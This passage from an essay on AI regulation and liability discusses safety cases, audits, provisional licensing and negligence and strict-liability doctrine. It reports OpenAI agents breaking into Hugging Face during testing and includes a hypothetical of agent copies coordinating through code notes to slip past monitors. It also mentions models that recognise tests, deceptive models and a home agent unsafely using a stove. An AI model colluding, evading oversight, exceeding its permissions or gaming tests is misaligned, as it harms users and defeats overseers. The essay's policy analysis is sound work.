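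n = ln(100) / (2δ²)

If δ is one in a billion per image, n is about 2.3 billion billion. Testing that many images would take about 73,000 years on a computer that tested a million a second. Counting passes and failures would require only about 4.6 billion tests, provided none failed, so a better formula could solve this part of the problem.

The bell-curve assumption is harder to fix. A one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of a few thousand will rarely contain anything beyond four. The developer can therefore check the middle of the curve but has to assume the shape of the tail, where the rare failures lie. When language models are tested with typing errors, their scores often fail even the ordinary check for a bell curve, and the formal guarantee then no longer applies. Levy and Perl report that the estimates can still be accurate, to within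 0.17 percentage points in one experiment. An error of that size is small enough for measuring a failure rate of 5 per cent, but it is more than a million times larger than a rate of one in a billion.

Such a certificate also depends on a list of conditions. Levy and Perl divide the permitted risk among them, multiplying how often each condition occurs by the chance of failure when it does. Suppose the permitted risk is one failure in a billion hours, a car meets strong glare in one hour out of 100, and the brakes fail once in 100 million such hours. Glare then accounts for a tenth of the permitted risk. If an unlisted condition occurs in one hour out of 100,000 and always causes a failure, it adds 10,000 times the total permitted risk, but the certificate's calculation does not include it.

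Levy and Perl acknowledge that their certificate does not cover events unlike those in the test. They have not yet certified a real system, and they leave open how to govern general-purpose models.

Aviation is also a less helpful precedent than it looks. The main standard for flight software, DO-178, prescribes how engineers develop and check the code. They do not prove by testing that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl cite a 2011 paper for the claim that no commercial aircraft had crashed because of a failure in software certified this way. But in 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software that worked as specified pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The error was in the specification, so measuring how reliably the software followed it would not have revealed the problem.

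A numerical limit is most useful for a part of an AI system with one clear job, such as a filter that blocks requests for instructions on making a particular weapon. For a general-purpose agent, a limit would be precise but would cover only a small part of what the regulator needs to assess.

### A written argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Industries such as energy and transport began using safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of following fixed design rules. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

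*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases because nobody yet knows which fixed rules would make a frontier model safe. A developer can use whatever evidence suits its system to argue that it is safe, and writing the argument down makes gaps easier to see. But the regulator has to make a subjective judgement about a long technical document, which the public may never see.

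So far, most such arguments have been that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which becomes harder to argue as models improve. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic. Once a model is clearly capable of serious harm, its developer has to argue instead that safeguards will contain it or that it will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues say researchers do not yet have established ways to support either argument.

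People who write a safety case naturally look for evidence in its favour. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, counters this by having them record every serious doubt about the argument, called a defeater, together with their answer to it. Suppose that a developer claims its coding agent can work on a bank's software for six months without causing serious damage. A much shortened case, with invented figures, might look like this:

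| Supporting claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach live systems | Security staff tried to break out of its test environment for two weeks and failed | The agent may find a flaw that they missed | A separate system cuts the connection if it sees unexpected traffic |
| A monitor catches harmful code | It caught 98 of 100 planted examples | Real sabotage may look different | Staff add new kinds of example every month |
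| A programmer checks every change | Programmers found most of the faults that the monitor missed | They may become careless | Nobody reviews more than 20 changes a day |

Suppose that several copies of the agent, working on separate tasks, start leaving notes for one another in the code. One copy moves a password check, and another, relying on a note, removes what looks like a duplicate. Each change is harmless by itself, so the monitor and the programmers approve both, but together the changes leave an account unprotected.

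All three supporting claims are still true, but the main claim is false because it relies on the mistaken, unwritten assumption that harmless changes add up to harmless software. Since the Hugging Face incident, a competent reviewer should ask what agents might do together. But a table of doubts can include only those someone has thought of, and a year earlier few would have thought of this one.

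A safety case cannot rule out an epistemic accident, but it leaves the dated record an investigator needs to tell whether the failure was a genuine surprise.

### The developer

Regulators could also examine companies instead of individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that models change too quickly for the law to define which ones it covers. Many proposals define them by the computing power used in training. But OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and it was almost certainly too small to fall under a California bill of that year. A law that applied only to models with known dangerous properties could be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

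Some dangers also come from how a company works. It might guard its research badly, use a risky model internally, or combine models that are safe separately but not together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. By contrast, a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later.

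Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but courts and bank regulators already know how to deal with such tricks, and there are few companies to watch. A more serious problem is that cheaper models from smaller companies may also become dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they don't have a very good answer.

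They leave open what the covered companies should have to do. One possibility is regular audits, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe in detail. Independent auditors would see confidential information and assess the company as a whole. An auditor who looks only at the main public model might correctly find it well controlled and miss a riskier one in internal use. The company might also add a tool or relax a filter the following week. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, with very rough estimates of cost:

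| Level | What auditors do | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spend weeks or a few months on one system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Spend months checking internal records, repeating some tests and interviewing staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
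| 3 | Work with the company for years, with full access to its models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; unknown weaknesses in the industry's best methods |
| 4 | Monitor continuously, assuming that the company may try to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 it described the higher levels as not yet feasible. A $1 million audit would cost 0.1 per cent of yearly AI development spending for a company at the $1 billion threshold, so expense is a weak objection. The auditors' independence is a bigger concern, because companies usually pay their own auditors. Several contributors to the proposal also work for organisations that carry out such assessments.

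Audits would be most useful against avoidable failures. An auditor who had interviewed several teams at OpenAI and read the alerts before the Hugging Face incident would have had a fair chance of connecting the warnings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that outsiders can assess several companies, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot. If the whole industry shares a well-founded but false belief about how to make models safe, though, even a level 3 audit may confirm that a company followed the best available practice and miss the danger.

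### What outsiders could confirm about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to being a safety case. Its section on misalignment rests on eight main claims, several of which concern unknown misalignment. For example, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations without the company noticing.

Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking hidden misalignment is unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It describes each as making hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger claim only if they are not all likely to be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists one possible shared reason among its limitations, which is that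 models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This could undermine both the current tests and the lessons from earlier models.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They could therefore support the conclusion about July's models, but not the parts of the argument that will matter most when models become more capable.

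The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its reasoning was coherent but not whether it described the company accurately. Still, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not use its right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but a regulator should not have to depend on a company's restraint.

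In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

METR had much more access when it examined the August report's section on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

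The public cannot fully check this work either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say how far they depended on the missing evidence. That is a reasonable compromise for a voluntary review, but for certification a regulator would need a legal right to see the evidence and staff who could understand it.

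### Provisional approval

A regulator can limit how long an approval lasts and which uses it covers. It can allow a system into service on a small scale, watch what happens and widen the permission later. Medicine and aviation both have versions of this.

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has approved some drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, usually requiring the maker to complete further trials. Aviation regulators once kept most twin-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. From 1985 they let certain aircraft fly up to two hours away, and later three, as the engines built a record of reliability.

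The Boeing 787 shows why the power to withdraw approval matters. Existing rules did not cover its large lithium-ion batteries, so the FAA wrote special conditions for them. Boeing estimated that a battery cell would overheat and release gas about once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours, two batteries failed within ten days, and regulators grounded the aircraft. Investigators never fully explained why the cells had short-circuited. The 787 returned to service that spring after Boeing put the batteries in steel enclosures that would contain a fire and vent the smoke outside. Boeing could protect passengers without knowing the cause because the enclosures would work however a fire started.

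A provisional licence for the bank's coding agent might set these conditions:

- **Use:** The agent may repair internal software but may not change the systems that move customers' money.
- **Scale:** Ten banks may use it for the first three months, and 100 after that if nothing serious goes wrong.
- **Monitoring:** The developer keeps detailed logs and compares the agent's actual failure rates with those in its safety case.
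- **Expiry:** Permission ends after six months, or earlier if the developer retrains the agent or gives it new tools.
- **Recall:** The developer must be able to shut down every copy within an hour, and must practise doing so.

Buhl and colleagues want each safety case to say how long it is valid and which changes would require a new one. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

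Suppose a model has an unlisted fault that appears once in a million uses. If a billion people each use it once on the first day, it will fail about 1,000 times before anyone can react. A trial of ten million uses would produce about ten failures, with a more than 99.99 per cent chance of at least one. This can reveal a fault that nobody predicted, provided someone recognises it when it appears. The trial also has to resemble later use. Ten cautious banks may not discover faults that careless users would, and agents may behave differently when thousands of them interact.

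Some failures make a trial useless or dangerous. If the first failure could kill thousands of people, limiting the number of users may not limit the harm enough. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall every copy. Approval at release can also come too late, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. A regulator would therefore also need to set conditions on testing and internal use of the most capable models.

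Withdrawing approval is also harder than the rules suggest, because customers come to rely on a product and its maker has a strong incentive to fight the decision. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A follow-up trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. An automatic expiry date helps because it makes the developer justify continued use instead of making the regulator prove that the product should be withdrawn.

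Provisional approval deals best with unforeseen failures, because it limits the damage while people learn. But the regulator still needs the other approaches. It needs a safety case to decide how small the first release should be, and audits to check that the developer is really monitoring that release. Where a component's job is measurable, a numerical limit can be one of the conditions of approval.

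### What the law requires before release

The EU's AI Act and the main US state laws mostly require developers to assess risks and document what they are doing about them. None of these laws requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before release.

The AI Act requires a form of certification for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Before such a system goes on sale, it must pass through a conformity assessment. In most cases, the developer carries out this assessment itself. These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

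The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and protect it from theft. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, including by making a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

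Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code partly resembles a safety case, because developers that sign it must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It also sets requirements for the company itself. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that this management works. They must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

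California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

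Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the two state laws fully cover only information security. None of these laws sets an acceptable failure rate. The Commission's power of recall comes closest to provisional approval, but a developer does not need permission to begin, and its right to continue does not expire.

### False assurance

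Certificates can make people less careful without making a system safer. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work as paperwork.

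Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this kind of criticism and report that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. The problem may be worse for AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verifying and auditing before the science can support it. Companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or disprove, and it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at alignment tests.

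These are good reasons not to issue a permanent certificate that simply calls a frontier model safe, but weaker reasons to have no certification at all. Without it, the public would have to rely on the developer's assurances, with even less evidence behind them. A regulator can reduce the danger by stating on the certificate which uses it examined, how much access its reviewers had, which doubts remain and when the approval expires. It can also publish the objections of reviewers who disagreed.

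A company should not be able to use the certificate as proof that it was careful, because the regulator knows only what it was shown, and the company may have known more.

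## Should a developer answer in negligence for harm it did not foresee?

Certification cannot prevent every injury. In the United States, negligence is the most widely available claim for someone hurt by an AI system. The developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on how broadly the court describes the harm.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, describes an agent that controls a home's thermostat, kitchen appliances and electric stove. The agent switches on the stove while the resident is asleep. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. To make the developer's defence as strong as possible, suppose that the heating had broken down, that the agent had instructions to keep the house at 18 degrees, and that it used the stove as a heater, which no agent had done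 before.

### Foreseeability at three stages

To win, the resident must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach in fact caused the harm, that the connection was close enough for the law to count it (proximate cause), and that there was an injury. Foreseeability matters to three of these five elements.

| Stage | Who decides | What must be foreseeable | What the developer might say about the stove |
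|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The judge | Depends on the state: anything from a general kind of risk to this injury to this person | Nobody could have expected an agent to heat a house with a stove |
| Breach | Usually a jury | A risk likely and serious enough to justify a precaution | No reasonable developer would have guarded against this |
| Proximate cause | Usually a jury | An injury of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless | The fire resulted from a freak chain of events |

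American judges have long disagreed about whether foreseeability should determine if a duty of care exists. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell, exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that courts should consider foreseeability under proximate cause.

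States still differ on how foreseeability affects whether a defendant owes a duty of care. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty. Oregon's courts in effect presume it, and those in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against one. New York's courts examine the facts of each case. The difference matters because a judge who finds no duty ends the case before a jury hears it.

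A defendant can breach its duty of care even if the exact injury was not foreseeable. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, whom Abungu cites, imagines two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because they took the same risk. Juries must also judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time, as the English judges did in the Chesterfield case.

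### How broadly to describe the harm

The resident and the developer could describe the same fire in several ways:

1. An AI agent may injure someone.
2. An agent that controls appliances may start a fire.
3. An agent may turn on a stove when nobody is watching it.
4. An agent with orders to keep a house warm may use the stove when the heating fails at night.

The developer could easily have foreseen the first three but not the fourth. The first is too broad to be much help in deciding what the developer should do differently. The fourth is so narrow that hardly any accident would be foreseeable by the same standard. Nobody can predict which pedestrian a drunk driver will hit, but that does not excuse the driver.

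The third description is the most useful because it suggests a precaution. The developer could make the agent get the resident's confirmation before turning on anything that gets hot. That would work whatever the agent's reason for using the stove, much as Boeing's steel enclosures could contain a battery fire however it started. So the stove fire is probably not an epistemic accident, even though the agent's reason for starting it surprised everyone.

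A court could describe the harm at the level of detail a careful developer would use when choosing precautions. This approach fits how juries are supposed to assess breach and would stop either side from winning just by how it words the harm, though it is not a settled legal test.

### Abungu's case for a broad duty

Abungu worries that judges will dismiss claims at the duty stage because an agent caused the injury in a new or obscure way. He proposes that courts treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of a developer's autonomous agent. In states that presume a duty, a developer could avoid that duty only for extraordinary reasons, such as national security. The rules on breach and proximate cause would not change, so the developer could still argue that it took reasonable care or that the particular injury was unforeseeable.

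In another of Abungu's examples, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state where courts examine the facts closely when deciding whether there was a duty of care, the developer could argue that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Under Abungu's proposal, the family would only have to show that the death belonged to the broad category. A jury would then decide whether the developer had been careful enough in designing, testing and deploying the agent.

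Abungu justifies this by arguing that developers choose to make their systems opaque and autonomous. Engineers simplify a problem by deciding what to leave out, which computer scientists call abstraction. AI developers leave out the rules and let training determine them, which makes the model more capable but harder to explain. They also decide how much the agent may do without asking. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let them avoid liability because of unpredictability they had accepted. American courts already shift the burden of proof in some cases where the defendant's own conduct made evidence hard to obtain, and Abungu wants them to apply the same reasoning here.

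Abungu considers three objections:

- **Opacity is inherent in such complex systems.** Abungu replies that developers chose the complexity and could have given more weight to known risks.
- **Companies invest heavily in making models easier to understand.** Abungu replies that they treat this as secondary to performance.
- **The whole industry uses these methods.** Abungu replies that an industry's customs can fall short of reasonable care, as courts have often recognised.

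### Is opacity really a choice?

The last of these replies is sound, but the first is weak. Abungu's examples of more transparent systems include decision trees, fixed rules and small neural networks. None of them can write software or hold a conversation as well as a frontier model. A developer that wants those abilities can currently get them only from an opaque model. Whether building one is a mistake depends on whether its benefits justify its risks across all its uses, and a jury hearing one injury case is poorly placed to decide that.

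The argument is much stronger for autonomy. The maker of the home agent could have left out control of the stove or added a confirmation step without making the product much less useful. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats foreseeability as one of several factors in liability for agents, alongside control, authorisation, reliance and departure from the assigned task. In the stove case, authorisation may be the easiest of these to judge, because somebody decided to let the agent use the stove unsupervised.

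A duty this broad would cover almost every injury that an agent causes. Abungu accepts this and relies on the later stages to separate good claims from bad ones. That is reasonable, because a judge who dismisses a case early may not have seen the evidence needed to decide whether the failure was a genuine surprise. But the reform would affect which claims reach a jury more than which ones deserve to win, and it would make no difference in states that already presume foreseeability. Abungu bases the case for urgency on how the doctrine works and on examples such as Kentucky, where judges had been ending too many cases before trial, rather than on a count of AI claims that have failed this way.

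The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would not help a company whose systems an agent broke into, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or a customer whose savings an agent lost. American negligence law is generally reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan would extend the duty differently, requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. One example is fraud, which Ramakrishnan considers readily foreseeable because frontier models have already behaved deceptively in tests.

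### Weil and Herbosch

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would broaden foreseeability at a later stage, proximate cause. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he considers a "capacious concept of foreseeability". As Abungu summarises it, a developer should be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm.

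Suppose the developer carelessly left out the confirmation step, and the obvious danger was a fire. But the stove overloads the wiring, the power fails, and the resident's breathing machine stops. On a narrow reading of proximate cause, the developer might escape liability because the injury happened in such an unusual way. On Weil's reading, it would probably be liable, since the general risk was that an unsupervised appliance would hurt someone.

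Abungu sees no need for this change because juries already treat both sides fairly at this stage. But Abungu also lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons claimants can lose at that stage, and accidents involving agents may often result from such chains. Weil's proposal would therefore fill a gap in Abungu's, and courts could adopt both. In a negligence claim, however, Weil's proposal helps only people who can already show that the developer was careless.

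In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch favors refining existing law rather than replacing it. Herbosch argues that an unpredictable system can still cause foreseeable harm, because anyone who relies on AI knows that it makes mistakes, and negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch adds that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume.

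Herbosch's conclusion may still hold for most accidents, even though one of its assumptions is out of date. Herbosch assumed that AI at the time could do only specific tasks, which made its possible harms easy to identify, and conceded that more general systems might cause unpredictable kinds of harm. Frontier agents are now much more general, but new abilities do not necessarily lead to new kinds of injury. The cooperation among OpenAI's agents was surprising, but it ended in a computer intrusion, which is an obvious risk when testing a model's hacking ability.

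### Proving that the developer was careless

A broad view of foreseeability does not settle whether the developer took reasonable care. Courts often approach this by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a confirmation step costs $2 per home, and that without it each home has a one-in-100,000 chance of a fire that does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $10 per home, so leaving out the step is negligent.

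The relevant probability is the one a reasonable developer would have estimated before the accident, which an outsider may find hard to reconstruct. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) notes that companies often claim they cannot know how their system reached a harmful decision. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, and finds that an expert could struggle to prove fault even with the defendant's documents, training data and logs.

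Claimants may also have trouble finding an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent organisations that test frontier models. Some of these founders probably still own shares in the companies, and the organisations depend on the companies for access to models.

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "malfunction doctrine", similar to one that many states already apply to defective products. If a model did something clearly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the claimant could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction but would not have to. The stove fire would probably qualify, because people clearly expect an agent not to turn on a stove while everyone is asleep.

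Inferring negligence from a malfunction seems fair if most such malfunctions result from carelessness. But the inference is least reliable for epistemic accidents, in which a careful developer's product fails just as badly as a careless one's. A developer with good records from before the accident would have a chance to show the jury that it had been careful.

Judging developers by what they knew also gives them a reason not to look for dangers. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the harms a developer can foresee depend mostly on how carefully it studies its own system, which it has little incentive to do. A study that reveals a danger could become evidence against the company that paid for it. Ramakrishnan, who broadly favours negligence liability, shares this concern and concludes that liability cannot replace pre-release regulation.

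Courts can reduce the problem by holding developers responsible for what they *should* have known. But a claimant may then have to show what a study would have found if the developer had done one. Rane suggests presuming that AI should not make decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut the presumption by publishing its findings about the model's behaviour, or by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its real uses. This would reward developers for studying their models, although neither they nor the court could be certain that the sample was representative.

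### What the courts have decided so far

The main rulings of 2025 and 2026 on chatbots do not settle how broadly courts will describe harm from AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let much of the case proceed. The company stressed in a statement quoted by Futurism that the court was not yet ready to rule on all its arguments. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the order did not establish what the company could have foreseen.

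In April 2026, another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, allowed a negligence claim against OpenAI to continue. The case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the ruling was about whether the case should wait for a similar one in state court. It did not address foreseeability.

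The arguments in these lawsuits are more revealing than the rulings, because each side describes the harm to suit its case. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports that the claimants in a suit over the death of a user named Shamblin say OpenAI failed to warn of "known or knowable" dangers of psychological dependency. The Tech Justice Law Project calls another user's death a foreseeable result of "deploying inadequately tested AI products at scale".

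OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, the company disputes causation instead. It says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

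In *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial in 2025, Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and prevented a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. The jury put about two-thirds of the blame on the driver and a third on Tesla, so Rane goes too far in writing that the jury found Tesla's argument unconvincing. The case concerned product liability rather than negligence, but it suggests that juries may hold a developer partly responsible when a user is inattentive, because inattention is easy to foresee.

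### Where negligence law stops

Suppose that in early 2024 a company fine-tuned a model on code that turned out to contain security flaws. It repeated the safety tests that were usual at the time, and the model passed. The company then released the model to a small group of customers and monitored their conversations. One customer followed the model's advice to take a dangerous dose of a medicine and was permanently injured.

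The customer could overcome most of the obstacles to a claim. Abungu's broad category would establish a duty if the model were an autonomous agent. Proximate cause should not be a problem either, because the model's advice caused the injury and harmful advice is a familiar danger of chatbots. Ramakrishnan's doctrine might get the case to a jury. But the customer would still have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. Nobody knew then that training on insecure code could make a model malicious on other subjects, and the company had already taken the general precautions that might have caught the problem without that knowledge.

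The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that holding people negligent for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make them more careful, because they cannot guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that a broad duty could still encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models, and would give injured people better access to the courts. Abungu is right about precautions as long as the developer still has reasonable ones to take. Once it has taken them all, the threat of a negligence claim can only push it to spend more than is reasonable or to keep the product off the market. The point about access to the courts is a good reason to compensate the customer, but it does not show that the developer was careless.

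Pinchas Huberman makes a similar point about machines that learn, whose harm may not be traceable to a wrongful act by any designer, manufacturer or user. Broadening the duty of care or proximate cause cannot solve this, because the missing element is breach. A court could hold the developer liable in negligence only by finding that it had been careless when it had not. If the court refused, the customer would bear the whole loss, as the two patients in Chesterfield did, unless some other rule made the developer liable without fault.

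## Should a developer pay when it was not at fault?

Under strict liability, the customer who took the dangerous dose could win without showing that the developer had been careless. The customer would still have to prove that the model caused an injury and, under the usual rules for products, that it was defective. A product can be defective even if its maker took every reasonable precaution, so strict liability can compensate victims of an epistemic accident when negligence law cannot.

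Supporters also expect strict liability to make technology safer. This is puzzling at first, because the developer in the example had already done everything a careful company would.

### What a careful developer can still change

The economist Steven Shavell resolved the puzzle by distinguishing how carefully a business acts from how much it does. Trout explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that a driver's level of care is how cautiously they drive each mile, and their level of activity is how many miles they drive. Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to consider them when deciding how widely to sell its product.

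Suppose an AI agent for the home earns its developer $6 a year from each buyer and brings no other benefit. Even with every reasonable precaution, each agent causes an average of $8 a year in damage to neighbouring homes. A developer liable only for negligence would sell as many agents as it could, and society would lose $2 a year on each. A strictly liable developer would lose the $2 itself, so it would improve the agent, sell it only where the risk is lower, or stop selling it.

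Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to look for dangers. Suppose a study costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing an easily repaired fault that would otherwise cause $30 million of harm. On average, the study prevents $3 million of harm that a strictly liable developer would have to pay for. A developer liable only for negligence may save nothing, because it does not pay for harm from a fault that no reasonable company would have discovered. Its findings could even become evidence against it, as Rane fears. A court could ask whether the developer should have done the study, but would find it very hard to judge the value of searching for a danger that nobody had named.

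Both incentives can work even if the developer cannot foresee the particular failure. It only has to recognise that a new system may behave unexpectedly when it decides how many copies to release and how much to spend on research. This answers part of Esper and Keating's objection that liability cannot make people guard against the unforeseeable.

### The cost of paying for the unknown

The rest of their objection still stands. However much research a developer does, some failures will surprise it, and making it pay for those will not prevent them. For such failures, liability serves only as insurance, and lawsuits are an expensive way to provide it. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2005 that people injured by asbestos had received only about 42 cents of every dollar spent on compensation and litigation.

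Strict liability may also keep useful products off the market, because a developer pays for all the harm but often receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a diagnostic model brings $100 of benefit each time a doctor uses it, the developer collects $10 of that, and the model's mistakes cause an average of $15 of harm per use. Society gains $85 from each use, but a strictly liable developer would lose $5 each time and withdraw the model.

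If hospitals were willing to pay more, the developer could raise its price. The objection is therefore strongest when most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument for prescription drugs in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). It refused to hold drug makers strictly liable for dangers nobody could have known about at the time of sale, partly because it feared companies would hold back new medicines or charge too much for them.

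Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could limit open-source AI and might push AI companies to compete with their customers. Open-source AI could suffer because a developer that gives away a model earns little from each use and cannot recall the copies. A developer that has to pay for accidents in its customers' products might prefer to sell those products itself, because it could then control how people use the model.

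### The state-of-the-art defence

Many legal systems compromise by making producers strictly liable but excusing them if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Courts have disagreed about whether to allow this defence and about what a producer must prove.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers with asbestos diseases and the families of workers who had died sued companies that had sold asbestos without a warning. The companies said that nobody had known of the danger to these workers until the 1960s. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow this defence even if it was true. It thought that producers could spread the cost through their prices, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. It also pointed out that what people know about a product's dangers depends partly on how much the industry spends on safety research.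 This is especially true of frontier AI, because the companies that build the models also do much of the safety research.

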